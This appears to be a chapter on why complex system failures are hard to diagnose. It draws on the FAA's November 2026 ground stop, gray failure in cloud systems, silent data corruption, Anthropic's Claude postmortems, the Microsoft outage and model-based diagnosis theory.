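### Recreating a failure without explaining it

Officials had a rough explanation within hours. Duffy said an old system had become overloaded. Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack and denied any link with the previous day's Microsoft outage.

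An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado several hours after it began, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA's early findings also pointed to a second possible source, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the network became stable once L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites. Service came back before anyone could explain why one router had affected so much of the country.

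L3Harris took the routers from both sites to Florida for tests, with engineers from the FAA, Juniper and Cisco assisting, according to FOX 4's *FAA ground stop*. On 17 November, Duffy told reporters that investigators had recreated what happened in El Dorado but still did not know the root cause.

These two statements are compatible because investigators can recreate a failure by assembling enough of the original conditions, without knowing which of them mattered or how they worked together. Avižienis and colleagues would say the fault had become "solid", but nobody had diagnosed it. The usual next step is to change one condition at a time and see whether the flood still occurs. Investigators could repair the fibre, turn off one setting on the router, or swap the older router for a newer one. They may have done all this, but they have not published such results.

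### Who says what went wrong

By early December, each organisation had its own account.

The FAA blamed a bad installation for the nationwide ground stop. Its administrator, Bedford, said a technician had decided to go ahead despite a defective fibre line. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also said the episode had exposed a flaw in the network's design. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* notes that his analysis was preliminary and that the agency was still evaluating it.

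Duffy gave the Senate a simpler version the next day. He said the router was sound but that L3Harris had configured it wrongly and put it in the wrong place, so messages circulated in a loop. He called this "our vendor's error". He also blamed inadequate monitoring of the network. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he accepted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better.

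In its statement of 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said that a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It did not mention the defective line or the technician, and KSL reported that the FAA had not independently confirmed the company's findings.

HPE, which owns Juniper, said that its equipment had worked as the installer had configured it.

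Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote in a post-mortem that the Wall Street Journal saw that L3Harris had left a broadcasting feature switched on in Juniper routers at the edge of the network. Routers with that feature belong at the centre, according to Cisco. A broadcast goes to many recipients at once, so a fault in it can spread further than a fault in a message to one recipient. Cisco also wrote that L3Harris had been slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that the setting was on by default, though its account is second-hand.

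Much of this is consistent. Perhaps an unnecessary feature was switched on, the defective fibre triggered it, the copper backup carried the messages onward, and older routers could not handle them. If so, each company could truthfully say that its own product worked and point to a condition that somebody else controlled. The selection problem from the Tuesday printer arises here too, with a contract worth $950 million a year at stake. Duffy also had a reason to stress the network's age, since he was asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise it.

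But the accounts disagree about whether the two routers are incompatible. Duffy and Cisco say the routers can work together if someone integrates them properly, while L3Harris says a permanent solution requires new software. The Wall Street Journal's sources said L3Harris had asked Cisco for this software. HPE told the Associated Press that it had received no such request, which is consistent with the sources' account. This may mean that L3Harris wanted to change how the older routers responded to the flood.

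### The other router in Texas

Amarillo could show which account is right, and it is the part of the story that officials have explained least.

On 17 November, Duffy said that L3Harris had installed 68 Juniper routers before El Dorado without any issues. Yet the Associated Press reported that another new router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had "also acted up". L3Harris told lawmakers that 69 of the new routers were operational, which matches Duffy's 68 plus the one in El Dorado, so the Amarillo router was probably among the 68. Duffy may have meant only that its installation went smoothly and that the trouble came later. In that case, his figure is not evidence that the routers were safe to leave running.

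Bedford mentioned no defective fibre line in Amarillo, so if the router there began to flood the network by itself, the El Dorado line cannot be an essential part of the explanation, and the broadcasting feature becomes the more likely cause. If the Amarillo router only reacted to messages from El Dorado, the fibre line and the forced installation may still have been necessary. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* says that the Texas upgrade made the problem worse, which is consistent with both possibilities. The recovery doesn't settle the question either, because L3Harris blocked both sites and the public accounts don't say whether blocking one would have been enough.

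The network's logs might show which router sent its messages first. Duffy told senators that L3Harris would not hand over the logs, and The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) quotes him as saying the company owns them. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to read all the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs but not copy them. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris on 2 December. The inquiry had produced no final finding by that date. The FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, still described the root cause as under investigation when Hanson consulted it on 30 November.

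Even if all 68 installations had truly been trouble-free, they would have offered limited reassurance. If one site in fifty had the conditions for a flood, 68 installations would still all go cleanly about a quarter of the time. At that rate, the FAA's plan to convert more than 3,600 routers would lead to about seventy floods. The agency had also tested the Juniper routers for a year at its technical centre, but those tests could reveal the problem only if they happened to reproduce the right combination of settings, lines and older equipment.

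### How well the case fits Perrow's theory

This case supports Perrow's premise about interactive complexity. Bedford said he was surprised that a device at a remote site could overwhelm the network. By his account, the cascade spread through the backup line, the sort of trouble Perrow expected from safety devices. No single part explains the result. The fibre defect alone should have affected only one radio site, and dozens of similar routers had run without bringing down the network.

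The case is less convincing as an example of a failure that people could not have foreseen or understood. In November 2009, a router upgrade by Harris, L3Harris's predecessor, also disrupted air traffic, delaying 820 flights. The department's inspector general traced that outage to a router that a technician had misconfigured, and the FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed. The agency and its contractor therefore had a precedent from seventeen years earlier, similar to Davis-Besse. In 2026, an FAA employee helped to find the source within hours, and Duffy and Cisco both think better monitoring would have found it sooner. If they are right, part of the difficulty came from poor monitoring rather than the network's complexity.

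The network was tightly coupled, so the flood destabilised 17 centres before anyone could contain it. The air traffic was not, because the FAA could still keep aircraft on the ground and controllers had enough working radio and radar to land those already flying. Perrow himself had thought that air traffic control was becoming less complex and less tightly coupled. A reactor core keeps producing heat while its operators work out what is wrong, but takeoffs can be delayed. This slack kept a confusing failure from becoming deadly, though thousands of flights were cancelled.

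The case gives little support to the conclusion that such accidents cannot be prevented. The technician could have stopped when the router would not configure, as the sailor on the *Carl Vinson* halted flights because of a missing tool. But it would be harsh to blame him much for continuing, since that was the only problem he could see and the site was minor. The design of the network offered a better chance of prevention. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on more than 60 other Juniper routers, which suggests that those sites did not need it. Limiting how many messages one site could send to the rest would also have reduced the flood, whether or not anyone knew about the fibre. Leveson recommends constraints of this kind, although nobody has yet shown publicly that either would have been enough.

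The centres became unstable before anyone could diagnose the problem, but after the failed installation L3Harris had 23 days to find out why the router would not configure before the second attempt.

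## Faults that normal measurements do not show

In Arkansas, the technician had a warning, because the router would not configure itself. In other cases, the people in charge check their instruments and find nothing wrong. An instrument measures one quantity in one place, and people infer the condition of the rest of the system from it, as the operators at Three Mile Island inferred from a lamp that a valve was closed. The inference can fail because the instrument doesn't test the part that users depend on, or because a faulty part produces wrong answers that look right. A good average can also hide a small group of users for whom little works, and a latent fault may have no measurable effect.

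### Gray failure

Large data centres always contain some broken parts, so their operators use software to find and replace them. Each computer sends a regular signal called a heartbeat, and if the signal stops, the software restarts the computer or moves its work elsewhere. This works well when a computer stops completely, but many computers are only partly broken and keep sending heartbeats.

In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) distinguish a system's "observer", the part that checks for problems so that repairs can start, from its "apps", the programs or people that use it. Differential observability means that the observer and an app differ on whether the system is healthy. If the observer detects a problem before any app does, repairs can begin early. Gray failure is the harmful case, in which at least one app detects a problem but the observer finds the system healthy,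 so no repair starts. The printer that would not print on Tuesdays fits this definition, since its queue listed every job as completed.

Huang and colleagues describe an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out virtual machines (simulated computers, several of which can share one physical computer). Some virtual machines developed severe network trouble, for instance because of a faulty driver, but the software that managed them kept receiving their heartbeats. Each virtual machine sent its heartbeat to a helper program on the same physical computer, which forwarded it over its own working connection, so the heartbeat never crossed the broken part of the network. Azure did nothing until a customer complained. In one incident, a virtual machine's network traffic dropped soon after Azure moved it to another physical computer, but the managing software recorded it as healthy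 except when the customer rebooted it.

Automatic repair can make a gray failure worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting fault hid this from the software that decided where to store data. The software kept sending data until the server crashed. The server restarted, looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. Eventually the software took the server out of service, which put more pressure on the others, and they began to fail in the same way.

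Backup equipment doesn't always help either. Data centres have many interchangeable switches, and the network routes messages around a switch that has stopped working, but usually not around one that silently loses a few messages. Suppose a request splits into *m* messages, and each goes through one of *n* switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 20 switches and 100 messages, this is 99.4%, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request. Adding switches then mainly increases the chance that one of them is bad.

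Gray failure also misleads people looking for the fault. If a storage problem cuts a virtual machine off from its disk, the machine crashes, and the monitoring software may report the virtual machine as the cause. Huang and colleagues describe teams at Microsoft that blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence. They say gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, a claim based on their own experience with Azure. Li and Huang were still making the argument seven years later in a talk also titled *Gray Failure* (2024).

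### Processors that compute wrongly

When a program gives a wrong answer, programmers normally look for a mistake in the program or its data, and trust the processor. In 2021, engineers at Google and at Facebook (now Meta) reported that some processors get certain calculations wrong without signaling an error. This is usually called silent data corruption.

Peter Hochschild and his colleagues at Google described the problem in *Cores that don't count* (2021). A core is a unit in a processor that carries out instructions. The team found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, and these cores worked correctly most of the time. One of them consistently made a mistake when encrypting data and the matching mistake when decrypting it. Data that it had encrypted therefore came back intact, and a test that did both steps on that core would have passed every time. When any other core decrypted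 the same data, the result was gibberish.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Harish Dixit and his colleagues at Facebook, describes a similar fault. A program that decompressed files first calculated how large each file should be. For some files it got a size of zero, treated them as empty and left them out. A database was later found to be missing data, though nothing had crashed. The engineers eventually traced the fault to one processor core, which calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 as 142. A general test of the processor's arithmetic would almost certainly have missed the fault.

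Later counts suggest that such processors are uncommon but that any large data centre will have some. Shaobu Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and found about 3.6 faulty ones in every 10,000. Meta's engineers reported roughly one fault per thousand devices in 2025. These rates are hard to compare because each company used its own tests, and a test detects only the faults it provokes.

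Training a large AI model is especially vulnerable to such faults because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. The chips combine their results after each step, so a wrong number from one chip can enter every copy of the model. If one chip in a thousand is faulty, a run on 16,000 chips would start with about sixteen faulty ones unless somebody had removed them. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That count includes only the cases that somebody noticed.

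In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues ran the same training steps on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they silently corrupted data. Most of the wrong results differed only slightly from the right ones, but the models could still end up with different internal values. In some runs, the training loss, the standard measure of a model's errors during training, suddenly jumped.

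When the loss jumps, engineers know to look for a fault. If the loss stays normal while the model drifts, they would notice only by comparing it with a fault-free copy of the same run, and for a large model a second run would cost as much as the first.

### Averages that hide a damaged minority

Suppose an AI model handles 90% of requests successfully. A fault then affects 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate by 40 points, to 50%. The overall rate falls by 0.8% of 40 points, or 0.32 points, to 89.68%.

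An ordinary test would not show this. If the test has 1,000 questions and the model has a 90% chance of answering each correctly, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its random variation) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points. The drop is a third of that. People often ignore differences smaller than two standard errors, and the test would need about 35,000 questions for the drop to equal two standard errors. Even then, random variation would make the measured drop smaller than that about half the time. If the engineers compare the new score with an earlier test score, which has its own random variation, they need about twice as many questions in each test.

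If the same fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by 6.4 points. That is almost seven standard errors on the 1,000-question test, so the drop would be hard to miss.

The fault is just as bad for the affected users in both cases, since half their requests fail when only a tenth should. If the engineers knew which requests to look at, a sample of twenty would usually be enough to detect the fault, because about ten would fail instead of the expected two. The test needs tens of thousands of questions only because it mixes the damaged requests with all the others.

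### Three faults at once in Claude

The success rates in that example are invented, but the shares of 0.8% and 16% come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults:

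- From 5 August, some requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared out traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely pieces of text likely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in a piece of code.
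- On 26 August, new code for choosing the next word exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Sometimes the most probable word disappeared from the choices.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test after making one. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, which made the bad answers harder to find and reproduce.

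An investigator would normally ask when the trouble began and what the affected users have in common. Here these questions had no single answer, because the pooled complaints came from three faults with different symptoms, which affected different models on different hardware. This also made remedies harder to test. If engineers had corrected one fault, complaints about the other two would have continued, and the correction might have seemed useless. The company did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change, because such changes were routine.

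Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September and began to correct the routing two days later. It says that users' examples of odd behaviour helped to isolate the faults. Specific examples, such as stray Thai words, were presumably more useful for this than a general impression that Claude had become less capable.

The compiler fault took longer to find because an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes vanished, and they added the workaround. By August 2025, they believed the root cause was a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before it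 and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic first saw this fault in a small model, Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

### Three changes to Claude Code

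Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. In a post-mortem published on 23 April, Anthropic traced them to three changes in the product. The underlying model available through its API had not changed, so testing the model alone could not have found the cause.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, to give users faster answers. Its tests had shown that answers would be much faster but slightly worse, and the company thought the change was worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had worked in this case, but the company had misjudged what its users wanted.

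The change of 26 March was supposed to make the program delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save time, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a fault, the program kept deleting the reasoning at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things and began to repeat itself. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the fault hard to reproduce. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and corrected it on 10 April. They later had two of the company's own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

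On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, the engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Because the three changes affected different groups of users at different times, the combined complaints again looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

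### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

In the Claude cases, a better test could have measured what was already going wrong, but Microsoft's fault had no effect until the day of the outage.

On 12 November 2026, the day before the ground stop, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed worldwide, along with many services that depend on it. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). It affected hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services in Britain, and some of them cancelled operations. One consultancy estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

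The fault was in Microsoft's gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on. In July, Microsoft had begun to install a fix for an earlier problem on these servers, and a fault in the fix caused lock contention. A lock allows only one task at a time to use a shared resource, and the others have to wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks were waiting that the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding.

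In his public explanation of the outage, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said that lock contention was worse on newer machines with more cores. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the company had mostly load-tested the software on weaker machines with fewer cores. The July change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the fault. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. The missing capacity alone would have raised the load on each remaining server by about 16%. Microsoft says its gateways could normally have handled all three conditions together. The report attributes the missing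 capacity to planned maintenance, but ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Lamanna had earlier blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day.

As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved automatically to the working servers, which then became overloaded. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but they failed because of a separate problem.

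Engineers who face a sudden failure usually look for the latest change and undo it, because this is often the quickest remedy and they can apply it before they understand the fault. Microsoft's most recent changes were the maintenance and the Teams move, about fifteen hours before the outage, and neither contained the fault. Teams did switch its traffic to another gateway, as did the file services SharePoint and OneDrive, and all three recovered earlier than Exchange Online. But the servers they left behind did not recover by themselves. Engineers had to restart them, and waiting users immediately overloaded each one that came back. Nathan Bronson and colleagues (2021) call such a failure "metastable", because it sustains itself after its trigger has gone.

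Going back to the previous version of the software probably would not have helped either, because any version from the preceding three months was likely to contain the July change. Lamanna said Microsoft's normal tools for reversing a change could not remove the fault quickly because it was months old. The engineers instead had to identify the fault and write a new update that restored the old code. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

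Finding the cause took time even though everybody could see that the service had failed. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, and it took the engineers until 19:20 to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge of traffic. By 07:20 the next morning, they had reversed the July change on part of the capacity. The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that an internal memo described the response as a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and the data they needed were scattered across several tracking systems.

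### What better monitoring would catch

In the cases of gray failure and hidden minorities, the problem was largely that the companies measured the wrong things. Azure could have read the network counters inside its virtual machines, which showed the trouble almost at once, and Huang and colleagues recommend doing so. Anthropic could have compared answers from its two kinds of server, and it has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

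Nobody can measure everything that users experience. Huang and colleagues point out that a cloud provider cannot track how every customer's program uses its service, and that too many test messages can overload an already strained system. The deletion fault in Claude Code would have appeared only in a test that left a session idle for more than an hour and then resumed it.

Data centres can catch faulty processors with test calculations whose answers they already know, but these tests reveal only the faults that those calculations trigger. Facebook's faulty core would have passed a test that used the 52nd power. Running every calculation on two different processors and comparing the results would catch far more faults, but would take about twice as much computing.

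Monitoring would probably have helped least with the Microsoft fault before November, because the gateways were working. A graph of how long tasks waited for locks might have shown a small rise at busy times, if anyone had looked at it. A load test on the newer servers with realistic traffic would have been more likely to reveal the fault. Better-organised data might have saved hours once the outage had started.

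More measurements also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company divides its requests into 200 groups, checks each group every hour, and raises an alarm if the success rate is at least two standard errors below normal. Chance alone will produce a drop that large in about 2.3% of checks, or roughly 110 false alarms a day. If the company waits for a drop of four standard errors, it will have only about one false alarm a week, but it will need four times as many requests to detect the same drop.

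How the company groups its requests matters more than the alarm threshold. In the invented example, if one group contains exactly the requests that the fault affects, its success rate falls from 90% to 50%, and about twenty requests are enough to trigger the stricter alarm. If the company groups requests by country and the fault affects every country equally, each country's success rate falls by only 0.32 points, the same as the overall average. The company therefore has to choose useful groups before it knows what the fault will be.

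False alarms take up the time of the people who diagnose real faults. Google's engineers investigated cores that their colleagues suspected were faulty, and could confirm a fault in only about half. The rest were either wrongly suspected or had problems that the engineers could not reproduce.

If software acts on alarms automatically, a false alarm can also cause damage, because removing a healthy server increases the load on the others. Several of Microsoft's planned repairs would limit the damage whether or not an alarm is correct. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company intends to divide its gateways into smaller zones and change how traffic moves when servers fail. The Korea Times reports that Microsoft is also working on load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the servers can handle the rest.

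## Locating a fault: the reasoning, its limits and automated diagnosis

Engineers learn from an alarm that something is wrong, but they still have to work out where the fault is. In the 1980s, computer scientists described this reasoning precisely enough for a program to carry it out. Their work also shows when the reasoning becomes slow, and when it cannot succeed however skilled the investigator is.

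### Reasoning from a model of the system

Much everyday diagnosis relies on experience. A mechanic who has heard a certain noise a hundred times knows which part usually makes it, but such experience is little help with a failure nobody has seen before. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a general theory of diagnosis without it, in which the investigator needs only a description of how the system should work and an observation that conflicts with that description.

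De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, worked through the method on a small circuit with three multipliers and two adders:

| Part | What it does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | multiplies 3 by 2 | 6 |
| M2 | multiplies 2 by 3 | 6 |
| M3 | multiplies 2 by 3 | 6 |
| A1 | adds the results of M1 and M2 | 12 |
| A2 | adds the results of M2 and M3 | 12 |

An engineer reads the two outputs, 10 at A1 and 12 at A2. She then looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. The set {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict because A1 would give 12 if all three parts worked, so at least one of them is faulty.

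The other conflict comes from A2, even though its reading is correct. Suppose M1 and A1 work. M1 gives 6 and A1's total is 10, so M2 must have given 4. Now suppose M3 and A2 also work. M3 gives 6 and A2's total is 12, so M2 must have given 6. It cannot have given both, so at least one of {M1, M3, A1, A2} is faulty. M2 is not in this set because the contradiction arises whether M2 works or not.

A possible explanation must include at least one part from each conflict. Reiter calls the minimal sets that do this diagnoses, but de Kleer and Williams' word, "candidates", is clearer here because several can fit the same evidence. M1 and A1 are both in each conflict, so either could explain the readings alone. M2 is only in the first conflict, so it must be paired with a part from the second. The four minimal candidates are therefore {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. In the third, M2 gives 4 and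 M3 gives 8, so their errors cancel out at A2. In the fourth, A2 wrongly adds 4 and 6 to get 12.

Each of the five parts may be working or faulty, which makes 32 combinations, and the two readings rule out only five of them. The remaining 27 are the four minimal candidates and the larger sets that contain at least one of them, because further faults are also consistent with the readings.

### Choosing the next measurement

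The engineer can narrow the list by measuring the wire between M1 and A1:

- If it carries 4, M1 is faulty, and this explains everything.
- If it carries 6, the minimal candidates are {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.
- If it carries any other number, M1 is faulty but cannot be the whole explanation. The minimal candidates are then {M1, A1}, {M1, M2, M3} and {M1, M2, A2}.

She should measure this wire first because M1 and A1 are the parts most likely to be faulty. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, then before any readings a given single fault is 99 times as likely as a given pair. As de Kleer and Williams point out, this is the only wire that can distinguish a fault in M1 from one in A1. If it carries 6, she can measure M2's output next. A 6 there would mean that A1 is faulty, and a 4 would mean that M2 is faulty together with M3 or A2.

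De Kleer and Williams' program, the General Diagnostic Engine, chooses which measurement to take next by calculating entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability that candidate *i* is the correct diagnosis. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates how much entropy would remain on average, and it recommends the one that would leave the least. It chooses only one measurement at a time because finding the best whole sequence would take too much computing.

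All this depends on the model being right. De Kleer and Williams note that when observations contradict the model, a troubleshooter assumes the device is faulty, while a scientist developing a theory concludes that the model is wrong. After a strange failure, investigators may not know which approach to take. An investigator of the *Mars Polar Lander* failure who assumed the design was sound would have looked for a broken part that did not exist.

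A program of this kind would not have corrected him. Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2014), in *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search*, observe that if the model describes only how parts behave when they work, "everything is broken" is consistent with any observation. The program can therefore always report broken parts, even when the mistake is in the design. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, already regarded diagnosing simple devices that do not change over time as a solved problem. They wrote that the unsolved problems were devices that change, complex devices, and parts that fail in ways the program does not cover.

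### How fast the possibilities multiply

A system with 100 parts has 100 possible single faults, 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, or 166,750 candidates in all. A test with a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list. Seventeen such tests can distinguish at most 131,072 candidates, so engineers need at least 18. If any number of parts may be faulty, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

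The minimum number of tests grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Going from 100 parts to 10,000 raises the number of singles, pairs and triples to about 167 billion, but the minimum rises only from 18 tests to 38. If the engineers can take out each of 100 parts and test it reliably, they need only 100 tests to decide among all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The number of trials becomes an obstacle when engineers cannot test the parts separately, or when every part passes alone and the fault lies in a combination. If two of 100 settings clash, and engineers can find them only by testing every possible pair, there are 4,950 pairs to test. At one hour per trial, testing them all would take nearly seven months, and testing all triples would take more than 18 years. A trial on a live network can also cause another outage, so the engineers may not be free to run it.

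Finding the candidates also takes computing. For a subtractor with only seven logic gates, Feldman and colleagues give a set of readings that leaves 96 of the 128 possible combinations of working and faulty gates. For larger systems, they summarise proofs that deciding whether a failure has an explanation with at most *k* faults is in general NP-hard. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For some restricted models, a program can find one minimal candidate quickly, but deciding whether there is another is still NP-hard, so it may be hard to confirm that a plausible explanation is the only one.

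Reiter's method of working from conflicts has the same difficulty. According to *A Final Determination of the Complexity of Current Formulations of Model-Based Diagnosis*, it splits one exponential problem into two, which the program has to solve one after the other. Researchers are still comparing ways to do the calculation, as in *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022). No algorithm can handle every model that Reiter's theory allows, because the theory permits descriptions in first-order logic, and no program can always tell whether a set of first-order statements is consistent. Reiter adds that this does not affect ordinary circuits.

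### Why real systems are often easier

Investigators seldom meet these worst cases. Most failures involve few faults, so investigators can start with the smallest candidates and stop early. If they assume a single fault, they only have to find the parts that appear in every conflict, which are M1 and A1 in the circuit. Records of how often each kind of part breaks also help them decide where to look first.

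The preference for single faults assumes, as Reiter says, that parts normally fail independently, but often they do not. Microsoft installed the same faulty update on its gateways around the world, so a great many servers had the same fault. An investigator who treated each server as a separate part would have considered this combination of faults extremely unlikely, although a single fault would explain it if the update were treated as a part.

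Diagnosis is also easier when designers limit the ways in which components can affect one another, as De Kleer and Williams note they usually do. Darwiche shows in *Model-Based Diagnosis using Structured System Descriptions* that if a diagram of the connections contains no loops, and each part depends directly on only a few others, a program can produce a compact description of all the candidates in time proportional to the size of the system. The more loops there are, the longer this can take, though more observations make the work easier.

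This partly answers Hopkins, who complained that Perrow gave no way to measure interactive complexity. Engineers can examine the connections in a diagram before a failure, and Darwiche recommends doing so when deciding which failures a diagnostic program should cover. But they can analyse only the connections somebody has drawn, and the connection that mattered in the ground stop was apparently missing from the FAA administrator's picture of the network.

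Investigators can also accept a less certain answer. Feldman and colleagues built a program called SAFARI that searches partly at random and does not guarantee the smallest explanation. On standard test circuits with several faults, it was several orders of magnitude faster than two exact methods, and it found explanations in cases the exact methods could not handle.

### Faults that no test can separate

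Suppose the circuit is in a sealed box. The engineer can choose the inputs and read both outputs, but she cannot reach the wires inside. One part now always gives a result that is 2 too low. M1 sends its result only to A1, so every input gives the same outputs whether M1 or A1 has this fault. She cannot work out which part is faulty with any amount of skill or computing, but she could still replace both, and the circuit would work.

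In a 1995 paper on discrete-event systems, Meera Sampath and colleagues gave a precise test for a related problem. They described a system as a series of events, such as a valve opening or a pump starting. Sensors report some of these events, but not the faults. A system is diagnosable if every fault can be identified from the reports within a limited number of later events. More exactly, for each kind of fault there is some number *n* such that, once the fault has occurred and *n* more events have followed, every history that fits the reports includes that kind of fault.

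A hypothetical unstaffed pumping station fails this test. The station reports "pump on" and "pump off" to a distant control room. If the main pump breaks, a backup takes over and sends the same two reports, so the control room staff cannot tell from them that anything has broken, though they will find out if the backup breaks too. If the backup sent a different report, they would learn of the fault the next time the backup started.

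A system also fails the test if its fault could stay hidden indefinitely. Suppose the broken pump matters only in a storm that requires both pumps. The storm might come tomorrow or in ten years, so there is no limit on how long the staff may have to wait to discover the fault. Microsoft's July change could also have stayed hidden indefinitely, at least from anyone who watched only whether the gateways responded. The gateways could have kept working for years if the three triggers had never coincided.

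Engineers can check for diagnosability before a system is built. In 2001, Shengbing Jiang and colleagues published a method that looks for two histories, one with the fault and one without, that could produce the same reports for ever. The time it takes grows at a manageable rate with the number of states the system can be in. The difficulty is the number of states, since a system of 30 parts with two states each can have more than a billion.

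The strongest claim is that nobody could diagnose a failure with any obtainable evidence. That doesn't follow from a system failing this test, because the test covers only a fixed set of reports. Someone in the control room could drive to the pumping station and look. The claim is more plausible for a space probe, which nobody can visit.

### Faults that come and go

De Kleer and Williams assume that a part behaves the same way throughout the investigation. Suppose M1 is faulty only some of the time. It gives 4 when the engineer reads the outputs, but 6 when she measures its wire a minute later. She then rules out M1 and suspects A1, which is working.

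Abreu and van Gemund (2009) developed a method for software that does not assume faults are permanent. It estimates how often a faulty component would still behave correctly and uses that estimate when ranking the candidates. They report that it did better than methods that assume permanent faults, on a standard collection of faulty programs and on real ones.

Intermittent faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a fault causes a failure once in a thousand runs, there is about a 5% chance of 3,000 successful runs in a row even without a repair. If it causes a failure about once a month, three months without a failure are equally weak evidence. The printer owner who thought that reinstalling OpenOffice had fixed the Tuesday printing fault had presumably tested it on another day.

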